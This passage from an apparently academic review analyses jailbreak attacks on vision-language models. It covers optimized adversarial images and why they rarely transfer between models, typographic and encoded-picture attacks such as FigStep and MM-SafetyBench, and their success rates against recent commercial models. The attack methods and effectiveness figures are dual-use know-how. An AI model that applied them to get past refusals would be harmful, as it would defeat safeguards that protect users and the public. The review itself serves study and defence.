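The continuity of pixels reasonably explains why attacks on vision models succeed so easily, but not why the models have weaknesses to exploit. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) states the usual view that these attacks are easy because pixels are continuous and gradients flow smoothly through them. However, Zou and colleagues' strings show that a model can have such weaknesses in a discrete format. A continuous format also need not have them, as Tanay and Griffin's black and white images show.

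A continuous input also tends to give the attacker more control over what the model receives, because a vector in a continuous space holds far more information than a word. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) separated the effect of this extra control from that of continuity by attacking small language models in two ways. Both times, he tried to force the model to continue a text with an exact sequence of random tokens. In one attack, he used gradients to change the vectors at the first few positions freely, without requiring them to match any token. In the other, he replaced the tokens at those positions, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn.

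In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker who controlled the vector at one position could dictate about 24 tokens of output. An attacker who replaced tokens needed about eight positions to dictate one token. The continuous attack was therefore about 200 times as strong per position. But each vector consisted of 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens amounts to about 16 bits. On capacity alone, one would expect the continuous attack to be about 520 times as strong, so token replacement was 2.6 times as efficient per bit. Fort took this as support for the hypothesis that adversarial vulnerability comes from a mismatch in dimension, with the attacker controlling far more input than the output requires.

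The calculation is rough, because the model probably does not use all 16 bits of each number, and a search that fixes one token after another may miss better combinations. Forcing a small model to write random tokens is also a different task from overcoming a refusal. But the result suggests that most of the extra power of a continuous input comes from its capacity. Smoothness makes it practical to use that capacity, since nobody could search 8,192 bits by trial and error.

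An attacker who uses an image has less freedom than Fort had, because the encoder and projector can produce only some vectors. But an image fills many positions, 32 in MiniGPT-4 and 1,024 in Chameleon. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one freely chosen vector could determine more than a hundred tokens of output. Even if an image gave the attacker much less control at each position, the total could still be more than enough, particularly if the attack only needs to make the model begin a harmful answer.

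Researchers still do not agree on why networks respond so strongly to changes that ought not to matter (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes that the cause is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions that stand for different concepts then have to overlap, so a push along one also moves others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and using adversarial training to change robustness also changed superposition. Adversarial training had the same effect on superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

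*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) likewise found in artificial settings that superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable. No one has shown that superposition causes jailbreaks. If it does, the weakness lies in how the network stores information, and an attacker could exploit it through any input, including text, that gives enough control over the internal state.

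The evidence so far supports a modest version of the optimization explanation. Continuous input reduces the computation needed to find weaknesses and gives the attacker more control, but at least some of the weaknesses exist without it. How much computation it saves is uncertain. On MiniGPT-4 the text search used twelve times as much computation and still did worse, while on Chameleon it used about three times as much and did better on the real model. Both figures depend on the search methods available at the time, and methods for text have had more room to improve.

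### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers remain easy to fool even after adversarial training, which was the best defense in all but one of the twelve combinations of dataset and image size that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested. On photographs of food at 400 by 400 pixels, an undefended ResNet50 classifier failed on 90% of images when pixel values typically changed by about a third of one brightness level, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training raised the change needed about sixfold, to two levels. Few people would notice a change that small, and someone attacking a chat model can make larger changes because they don't need to hide them. The smallest limit that Qi and colleagues set was eight times as large.

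Optimized text also remains a threat. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists searches over tokens among the main ways to break safety-trained models. *SALSA* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute because it learns what effective strings have in common and generates new ones on demand, instead of running a new search for every attack. These strings cause violations across many requests and models. If this approach continues to improve, text will lose some of the protection it got from the amount of compute a search requires.

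It is harder to say how the strongest commercial models would fare, because their weights are private and outsiders mostly have to test them with inputs optimized on other models. When such an input fails, that is weak evidence that one optimized on the commercial model itself would also fail. The developers can optimize inputs on their own models. According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI confirmed similar threats in private tests of GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input, and added protections against them.

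## Why do optimized images rarely work on a second model?

Attackers without access to a model's weights depend on transfer from another model. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) made a large-scale attempt to produce image jailbreaks that transfer, and mostly failed. There had been good reasons to expect transfer, since adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, and some of the text strings that Zou and colleagues found on open language models also broke closed ones.

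### Forty models and almost no transfer

They attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built themselves. Most belonged to the Prismatic family, whose models differ in their encoders, language models and training data, so the researchers could see whether any of these affected transfer. They also varied the starting image and the set of harmful requests used in the search. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers for being both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

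The first experiment used images optimized on 30 models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for but had little or no effect on any other. Images transferred no better when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. Safety training of the language model also made no difference, so stronger refusals in the second model do not explain the failures.

A common remedy is to optimize one input on several models at once, so that it does not depend on the quirks of any single model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the search, but it did not jailbreak any model outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many search steps as jailbreaking one.

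They suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom. They were searching among about 10^1,900,000 possible images, compared with roughly 10^100 text strings of the length that Zou and colleagues used. With so many candidates, a search can find an image that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth.

### Partial success between near-copies

Optimized images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started with the same encoder, language model and projector weights. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus extra data. An image optimized on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

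Another test followed a single model through training. An image optimized after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

The third test compared two models trained from the same starting point. The first model's projector and language model were trained together throughout, while the second model had an extra stage beforehand that trained only the projector. An image optimized on the first model had no effect on the second. Since the extra stage changes only the projector, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image vectors enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer.

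An attack transfers much better if the image is optimized on enough near-copies of the target model. An image optimized on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as one optimized on the target itself, but the model with the extra projector stage again resisted the attack.

The same failure occurs in models without a continuous projector. Rando and colleagues optimized images on the smaller of two Chameleon models, which turn images into discrete tokens, and tried them on 80 new requests. None succeeded on the larger Chameleon. The success rate on a version of LLaVA rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one extra request. Images from one of their two methods could not work after the real rounding step, but images from the other method could, and they also failed to transfer.

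Optimized text did better in the same test, but not reliably. The best string raised the attack success rate on LLaVA to 41.3%, while another, optimized on more requests, resulted in a rate of 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack. No string exceeded 6.3% on the larger Chameleon model.

### Why an earlier study found more transfer

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimized images transferred among three models. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use the language model Vicuna, while the version of LLaVA they tested uses Llama 2 Chat. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations in their test, in which the models continued sentence openings.

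| Image optimized on | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary picture) | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every image had some effect on every model, but images transferred best between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, the two models that share Vicuna. An image optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate by 23.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 27.1 points from InstructBLIP's own image. An image optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's rate by 8.7 points, compared with 43.1 for LLaVA's own image.

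These figures probably overstate how well jailbreaks transfer. For each pair of models, the table shows only the strongest of four kinds of image. The figures also count toxic continuations, which are easier to obtain than the useful answers to harmful requests that Schaeffer and colleagues required. The models were also trained differently. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both keep Vicuna's weights unchanged, whereas the Prismatic models' language models were trained along with the projector. Two Prismatic models that started from the same language model therefore ended up with different versions of it, which may be why a shared starting point did not help jailbreaks transfer between them.

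The way a study counts successes can make images appear to transfer. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that their images transferred to several open models, but they counted any answer that did not open with a stock refusal phrase as a success, and they gave no success rates without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues sent the request from one of Niu and colleagues' published examples to the same model without the image and got an almost identical answer. Niu and colleagues' reported success rate for that model, about 25%, was also close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack.

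### The same function in different coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* offers a geometric explanation. It distinguishes attacks on a model's input, which other models can also receive, from attacks on its internal vectors, which may mean something different in another model. The argument starts with two networks that compute the same function.

Suppose the first network turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) of H numbers, and then computes a score

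f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a fixed list of weights. The score could be how strongly the model leans towards a harmful answer. The second network is a copy with its internal coordinates rotated. If Q is a rotation, its internal vector is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The two rotations cancel, so

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

and both networks give the same score for every input. Any change to x that raises the score of one therefore raises the score of the other by the same amount. An attack on the shared input transfers perfectly.

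Now suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal vector. In the first network the score changes by w · δ. For a δ of fixed length, the best choice points in the same direction as w. In the second network, the same δ changes the score by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The second network responds as if someone had rotated the attack first. The share of the original effect that survives is

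R = (w · Qw) / |w|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and its rotated copy.

If Q is a random rotation, the rotated copy points in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, and none is special, so the average of R² is 1/H. R is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network the wrong way. Its expected size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

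√(2 / (πH)).

With 4,096 internal dimensions, which is common in language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this comes to 0.012. An attack on one network's internal vectors would thus have about 1.2% of its original effect on the other network, in a random direction. The probability that at least a tenth of the effect survives is less than three in a billion.

An image, however, is an input, and both models receive the same pixels. Two vision-language models that computed the same function would fail on the same images, whatever their internal coordinates. The explanation therefore also requires that an optimized image act more like an attack on internal vectors, because each model's projector maps images into the language model in its own way. Training encourages projectors to convey similar content from ordinary photographs, but does little to make them match on the strange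 images that a search finds. Adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, even though those also differ internally. The explanation therefore holds only if the differences between projectors are unusually large, which has to be measured.

### Tests of the geometric explanation

The first tests used image classifiers and language models rather than vision-language models. Attacks on an image classifier's internal vectors worked on that classifier as well as ordinary adversarial images did, but failed on other classifiers. In the language model tests, researchers replaced words at the start of the input with freely optimized vectors. These vectors jailbroke the model they were made for but failed on independently developed models with the same number of internal dimensions.

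The researchers then made 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model by training it further on three datasets and saving copies along the way. Attacks on internal vectors now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other versions as on the one attacked. The average cosine between the versions' internal vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Some of the independent models were almost identical on a second measure, which ignores rotations. Those models seem to organize text similarly but in different coordinates, as in the derivation.

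For vision-language models, the comparison used 100 ordinary pictures. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but by the last layer, models with the same underlying language model had become similar again. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and projector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model, the attack transferred. This attacker has more freedom than one who controls only the pixels, so excess freedom cannot be the only reason image jailbreaks fail to transfer. The attack is a laboratory test, however, because users of a hosted model can send images but not internal vectors.

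Text jailbreaks optimized on vision-language models did transfer to other vision-language models, so these models are unlikely to resist transfer in general. This suggests that the obstacle is in the image pathway. The explanation is less certain for Chameleon, which has no projector of this kind. Its two sizes might represent images differently, but the tests covered only models with projectors. Real networks also differ by more than a rotation, so the 1.2% figure illustrates the mechanism and does not predict the success rate of any actual image.

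Independent evidence from text jailbreaks also links transfer to similarity between models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 text jailbreaks on 20 open models and compared all 380 ordered pairs. They measured similarity by checking whether two models represented the same harmless prompts as close to each other. The more similar the models, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, jailbreaks made for the imitator worked better on the original, which suggests that similarity helps cause transfer.

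The similarity measure ignores rotations, so it can rate two models as similar when they organize ideas alike but use different coordinates. Text jailbreaks can transfer between such models, as the derivation predicts for attacks on a shared input. A freely optimized internal vector needs the coordinates to match as well in order to transfer.

### What failed transfer says about the two explanations

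These results favor the optimization explanation for optimized images. Such an image works almost only on the model it was optimized on, so it must exploit details of that model. If unfamiliar images were enough to take a model outside its safety training, a second model should often comply too, because the image is just as unfamiliar to it and the typed request is the same. Angell and colleagues similarly conclude that text jailbreaks do not succeed merely because safety training fails to generalize.

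But the optimization explanation alone does not predict that transfer would fail so completely. Explaining why images transfer less well between vision-language models than between classifiers also requires the geometric account, or something like it.

Transfer is also an imperfect sign of mismatched generalization. The 2026 version of Angell and colleagues' *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks asking the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than ciphers did. Ciphers are the standard example of mismatched generalization, but they work only on models that can read them.

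None of this shows that closed models are safe. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable images are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Two 2026 papers, *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* and *Jailbreak Connectivity* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, report optimized images that work across several models. The models in the second paper include closed commercial ones.

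Keeping a model's weights private also protects it less if closely related models are public. A company that releases an open model and sells access to a further-trained version gives attackers conditions close to those in which optimized images did transfer. If no closely related model is public, attackers may not need optimized images, because unoptimized images that contain the request can affect many models.

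## Do unoptimized pictures get past refusals that hold in text?

Soon after the first optimized images, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) found in *FigStep* that a plain picture of a harmful request could also get past a model's refusals, without optimizing the picture or having access to the model's weights. They turned harmful questions into pictures of text and typed only a neutral instruction next to them. The attack succeeded on an average of 82.5% of requests across six open vision-language models. Adding random noise to the pictures did not stop it, as one would expect if the attack works because the model can read the words.

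Gong and colleagues concluded that safety training on text had not generalized to image inputs. They argue that a model learns to give a word in a picture the same meaning as the typed word, but not to treat it with the same caution. However, the attack also reworded each question and gave the model a harmless-looking task to complete, and either change might have weakened refusals in text as well.

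*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures of words with pictures of things. In a first test, the researchers typed harmful questions to LLaVA-1.5 and attached a photograph. When the photograph was unrelated to the question, the model answered about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those asking for hate speech. It answered far more when the photograph showed the question's subject. The researchers suggested that a related picture engages the parts of the model that connect images with text, and that those parts were trained without safety examples.

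Their main test moved the harmful phrase out of the typed question and into the picture. On the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for the typed questions, 45.4% with a generated picture of what the phrase describes, and 71.5% with a picture of the written phrase. These averages include five categories, such as legal and financial advice, in which the model already answered at least 79% of the typed questions. Over the other eight categories, the averages are 11.4%, 16.1% and 55.2%, so the written phrase raised the success rate far more than the generated picture did. The generated pictures' weak effect is not good evidence that the model's refusals are sound, because LLaVA may not have recognized what some of them showed. Adding an instruction to reject malicious questions significantly reduced the success rate, which suggests that the models could detect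 much of the harm when told to look for it.

HADES, an attack published in 2024, embedded and amplified harmful content in images, raising the rate of harmful responses by 20 to 40 percentage points. Chen and colleagues point out that it also changed the typed request, so the increase can't be attributed to the image alone. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) introduces a newer test, with 400 pairs of images and questions that move a harmful request into a scene. Some of the images are redrawn as pencil sketches or pixel art.

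### The older attacks on newer models

Azulay and colleagues reran these attacks, and ran four of their own, on six leading models. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and in most cases allowed five tries per request. Three language models classified each response by majority vote as a refusal, a misunderstanding, a partial answer or a full answer. An attack succeeded if any try produced a full answer. In one published example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave detailed criminal instructions and then refused, which the graders counted as a full answer.

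All three graders agreed on 84.3% of responses, and only 3.8% of their disagreements were between a refusal and a full answer. Two of the graders were also among the models tested. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each older attack succeeded within five tries.

| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
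| FigStep | 45.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 49.1 |
| MM-SafetyBench, written phrase | 5.0 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture of the thing | 6.3 | 10.8 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 11.5 | 6.1 | 20.3 | 6.8 | 60.8 | 44.6 |
| HADES | 9.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 13.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 |

FigStep's average success rate across these models is about 22%, compared with 82.5% on the open models of 2023. The two studies used different requests and graders, so the exact size of the drop is not very informative, but a picture of a written request is clearly no longer a reliable way past refusals. It still works on some models, and results can vary widely even within one family. The larger Qwen3-VL model complied with about half the requests and the smaller one with about a ninth.

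The more effective type of picture has also changed. Pictures of written phrases worked much better than pictures of things on LLaVA-1.5, but pictures of things now work better on Gemini 3 Flash and both Qwen models. This may be because developers trained newer models to refuse harmful writing in pictures, but the success rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Pictures against equally disguised text

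The early studies mostly compared a picture with the plain typed request. Azulay and colleagues instead compared each of their own attacks with a matched text control.

The first attack uses visual symbols to stand for the words of the request, and its text version uses invented words. The second and third are replacement attacks, which swap a harmful object or word for a harmless one, so the model has to infer the original from the context. Both have the same text control, which consists of sentences with a word replaced. The fourth attack uses riddles whose answers supply the missing parts of the request. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the text version, followed by that of the picture version.

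| Model | Encoded request | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | no text result / 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |
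| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |

The attack worked better as a picture in 11 of the 23 comparisons and as text in 12. The table does not show a consistent advantage for either format, although Azulay and colleagues take their results as evidence of a systematic gap between text and images. Riddles worked better as text on all five models that had results for both formats. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable to text in three of the four attacks.

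The strongest evidence for the generalization explanation comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, where 65 of the 159 encoded requests succeeded as pictures and 17 succeeded as text. On Qwen3-VL-235B the counts were 137 and 138. On GPT-5.2 they were 13 and 9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The attacks' success also depended on the subject. For encoded requests about cybercrime, the success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 6.1% in text to 72.7% in pictures, while for misinformation it was 33.3% in both. GPT-5.2's failures on encoded requests were nearly all misinformation. Its refusals were firmest on chemical and biological requests, none of which it fully answered in the four picture attacks or their text versions.

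### The image or the disguise?

Encoded text alone succeeded on 85% to 89% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models, so a picture could add little. Their refusals did not carry over to an unfamiliar way of writing, much as GPT-4's did not carry over to Base64 in 2023. This is mismatched generalization, but the mismatch is between familiar and unfamiliar wording, and both can be text.

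Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o also suggest that the disguise gets requests past refusals. Plain pictures of written requests all failed on that model, with a top score of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 counted as a success. Two attacks that put a disguised version of the writing in the picture succeeded on 81% and 83% of the same requests. GPT-4o's refusals thus extended to words in pictures but usually failed when those words were disguised. Chen and colleagues did not test the same disguises as typed text, so the image format may also have contributed.

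Success also depends on the type of disguise. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the same two attacks succeeded on 90% and 41% of requests. The generalization explanation can account for this gap if the model reads one disguise better than the other, but the general claim that refusals do not carry over to images would not predict such a large difference between two images with the same request.

Counting each request once, encoded requests succeeded about nine times in ten against Gemini 3 Flash and about one time in seven against Gemini 3.1 Pro, with similar rates for text and pictures. Whatever made Gemini 3.1 Pro more robust to encoding protected it in both formats, so a safeguard can evidently extend from one format to another, at least when the request is disguised the same way.

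Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, refusing 95.2% of the individual attempts that used encoded text. Anthropic may have trained it on text ciphers specifically, as the company apparently trained Claude v1.3 on role-play attacks. If so, the model learned to refuse a known trick in text but did not recognize the visual version. Its refusals would still have failed to generalize, but the failure would show that one defense was narrow and would be weaker evidence of how the model treats harmful pictures in general.

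### Misunderstanding

A low success rate is evidence of safety only if the model refused, and many of these attacks failed because the model misread the request. Let c be the share of attempts that produced a full answer and m the share that the graders marked as misunderstandings. Among the attempts that the model seems to have understood, the success rate is

c / (1 − m).

Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 13.5% of encoded pictures and misread 37.2%, so it complied with 21% of those it read correctly. For encoded text, it complied with 3.9% and misread 0.6%, which gives 4%. Misreading therefore made the gap between pictures and text look smaller, and a model that read pictures more accurately but had the same refusals might have complied more often.

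Azulay and colleagues suggest that riddles worked less well as pictures because models misunderstood them more often. Their figures support this for Qwen3-VL-235B, which misunderstood 70.4% of attempts with picture riddles and 38.1% with text riddles. Excluding those attempts, the success rates are almost equal, at 56% for pictures and 55% for text. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the corrected rates are 17% for pictures and 35% for text. Claude seems to have refused picture riddles more readily than text riddles even when it solved them, whereas it did the opposite with encoded requests. This correction is rough, because the requests a model decodes may differ from those it doesn't. Still, a single weakness in Claude's handling of images seems unlikely to explain both results.

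In the replacement attacks, the two Qwen models misunderstood between 45% and 65% of the attempts with pictures and refused between 2% and 16%. Most of the unsuccessful attempts on these models therefore failed because the models misunderstood them. The models also misunderstood 48% and 60% of the text versions of these attacks.

### Repeated tries and instructions to decode

A difference between formats can look larger after five tries than after one. On Claude Haiku 4.5, encoded pictures had an advantage over encoded text of 11 percentage points on a single try and 30 points after five.

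When a word was replaced, the picture helped mainly over repeated tries. On a single try against Qwen3-VL-32B, the picture succeeded on 36.8% of requests and the text on 35.6%. Within five tries, the picture succeeded at least once on 58.1% and the text on 39.0%. The picture's successes were spread over more requests, while the text kept succeeding on many of the same ones. An attacker who can retry would do better with the picture, but this is weak evidence that the model's refusals are worse for images.

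Extra tries can also hide a difference. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the success rate on the first try was 7.5 points higher for encoded text than for encoded pictures. After five tries the two were level, and both had succeeded on most of the requests.

The results for replaced words are also uncertain because the paper uses two definitions of success. The main part counts only full answers, while the appendix on this attack also counts partial ones. If the published picture rates follow the looser rule, they overstate the picture's advantage. The difference would matter most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave partial answers in 33.8% of attempts with the text version, far more often than it gave full ones.

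All four attacks also told the model to work out the hidden meaning and then carry out the task. In early trials without such an instruction, models often just described the pictures. The instruction helps the model understand the request, but it also introduces competing objectives, which could explain some of the successes in both formats. For encoded requests, the instructions were the same in text and pictures, so they cannot by themselves explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the two differently. The comparisons also don't show how often the attacks would have worked on a model that could decode the request without being told to act on it.

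### The same words with different images

Chen and colleagues kept the harmful wording constant and changed the image around it to find out which property of the image mattered. They tested 313 requests on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

A harmless, unrelated photograph made little difference. It lowered the success rate slightly on four models and raised it on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking from 8.6% to 10.9%, the largest change in either direction. So adding an image does not by itself disable refusals on these models, though blank images have larger effects on some others. The composite picture that carried parts of the request succeeded about as often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B as on GPT-4o. It succeeded on 60% of requests to Gemma-3-4B and 84% of requests to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

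The composite contains the writing and several surrounding scenes. To test whether the scenes' meaning mattered, Chen and colleagues compared scenes generated to match each request with scenes made for a different request. They kept the writing, the layout, the number of scenes and the measured visual detail the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the swap reduced the success rate from about 23% to 11%. This is a cleaner test of Liu and colleagues' idea that related pictures weaken refusals, and it supports a modest version of that idea.

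In 84% of cases, however, the new scene belonged to a different category of harm, and a second harmful subject might have made the model more likely to refuse. When Chen and colleagues swapped scenes only within a category, the rate still fell, by 0.09. But they tested only harmful replacements, so the experiment cannot show whether related scenes make the model more likely to answer or unrelated harmful scenes make it more likely to refuse. By a rough keyword count, apparent refusals rose from about 50% of responses to 64%, which fits either explanation.

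The effect also may not extend beyond this model, since none of the other four showed a statistically clear change. On a second set of 119 requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell by 0.06, which was not significant, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 0.13 or more. The size of the original drop also depends on the judge, and was 0.21 with a different one.

A rendering change that did not alter the image's meaning had a larger effect on Gemma-3-4B. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of the composite, both using photographs from the same unrelated pool. The attack succeeded on 60% of requests when the photographs had white padding around them and on 41% when they did not. White pixels made up 84% of the padded image and 33% of the unpadded one. The two versions also resized the photographs differently, and each success rate is based on one response per request, so the padding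 may not be the whole cause.

Neither failed generalization nor adversarial vulnerability directly predicts this gap. The padding does not change the picture's meaning, so a failure to recognize harmful meaning in images would not explain the gap. Nobody searched for a rendering that would get past the model's refusals, though such a search would exploit this kind of sensitivity to rendering details.

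### Claims that failed their controls

Chen and colleagues tested a claim by the inventors of the composite attack that its visual complexity distracts a model from safety. When every image included the written part of the request, the success rate was 46.0% with one distinct surrounding picture and 45.4% with nine. In their earlier experiments on Gemma-3-4B, the rate had risen from 2.9% with one panel to 45.7% with twelve, but they then found that the images with one or four panels had left out the written part. They did not repeat the panel comparison with the writing always present, so the effect of the number of panels remains an open question.

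Another apparent effect disappeared when Chen and colleagues collected more responses. Changing the size of the writing seemed to raise the success rate on Gemma-3-4B by 7 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.003. With three responses per request, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was indistinguishable from zero. Of 13 main tests, five remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Chen and colleagues could attribute only the swapped-scene result to a single measured property of the image, and they chose the rule for making such attributions after collecting the data.

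A proposed defense against composite attacks also performed poorly. It would filter out unusually dense pictures, on the assumption that the attacks work by packing an image with detail. Chen and colleagues found that a filter based on file size would have to flag 67% of harmless panels to catch 80% of panels from attack images.

Their results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a hosted service can produce a misleading pattern. The success rate was 0% when visual noise surrounded the writing, compared with 32% for unrelated photographs. According to the logs, however, Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty response to all 313 requests with noise, so the model had not refused any of them. The service also blocked 41.5% of requests with related scenes and 4.2% of those with unrelated photographs. Related scenes succeeded less often than unrelated photographs across all requests (22%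 against 32%), but slightly more often among the requests that got through (38% against 33%). Neither comparison isolates the model's own behavior, because the service blocked some kinds of image much more often than others.

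## Does the model miss the harm, or register it and answer anyway?

When an image gets a model to answer a harmful request, the model may have missed the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. The image may also simply make the model more or less ready to refuse requests of every kind, harmful or not. These explanations can't be distinguished by the success rate, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and by measuring and changing the models' internal states.

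### Sensitivity and refusal threshold

A model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become worse at telling them from harmless ones. Or it may tell them apart as well as before but refuse only when a request seems more harmful than it previously had to. Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions, to separate these two changes.

The method treats the apparent harm of a request as a number that varies from request to request. Suppose this number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d′/2 for harmful requests and −d′/2 for harmless ones. The model refuses whenever the number exceeds a threshold c. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

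z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c.

Solving these equations gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A higher threshold, c, means the model refuses fewer of both. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, for three of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Model and input | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
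|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, text only | 61.8 | 20.9 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean, blank image | 29.3 | 4.8 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, text only | 90.1 | 40.0 | 1.53 | −0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, blank image | 96.8 | 74.1 | 1.19 | −1.25 |
| Pixtral-12B, text only | 48.2 | 3.6 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Pixtral-12B, blank image | 23.8 | 4.2 | 1.01 | 1.21 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean without an image, z(H) is 0.30 and z(F) is −0.81. The sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), is therefore 1.11, and the threshold, minus half their sum, is about 0.25. With the blank image, z(H) drops to −0.54 and z(F) to −1.66, so the sensitivity hardly changes while the threshold rises by 0.85. If the image had only hidden the harm, the refusal rate for harmful requests would have fallen towards the rate for harmless ones, which would have stayed the same.

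Pixtral-12B comes closer to that pattern. The blank image halved its refusals of harmful requests but left its refusals of harmless ones almost unchanged, so its sensitivity fell sharply. But an ordinary photograph reduced its sensitivity by only 0.18, so images in general may not have this effect.

The calculation rules out a large loss in LLaVA's ability to separate the two kinds of request, but it cannot show whether the blank image raised the threshold for refusal or lowered LLaVA's estimate of harm for every request. A uniform drop of 0.85 in that estimate would change both refusal rates exactly as observed. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether an image changes a model's judgment of harm.

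### How general is the effect of a blank image?

Of the 22 model settings, ten became clearly stricter with the blank image and seven became clearly looser. The largest changes in the threshold were a fall of 0.76 in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and a rise of 0.95 in MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning on. Each setting was tested on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, which made many of the harmless requests hard to tell from harmful ones.

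In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly on both harmful and harmless requests, and in each setting the two changed in the same direction. A model that had stopped recognizing harm would not also become less likely to refuse harmless requests. Sensitivity fell in eight of the 22 settings, rose in three, and showed no clear change in the other 11.
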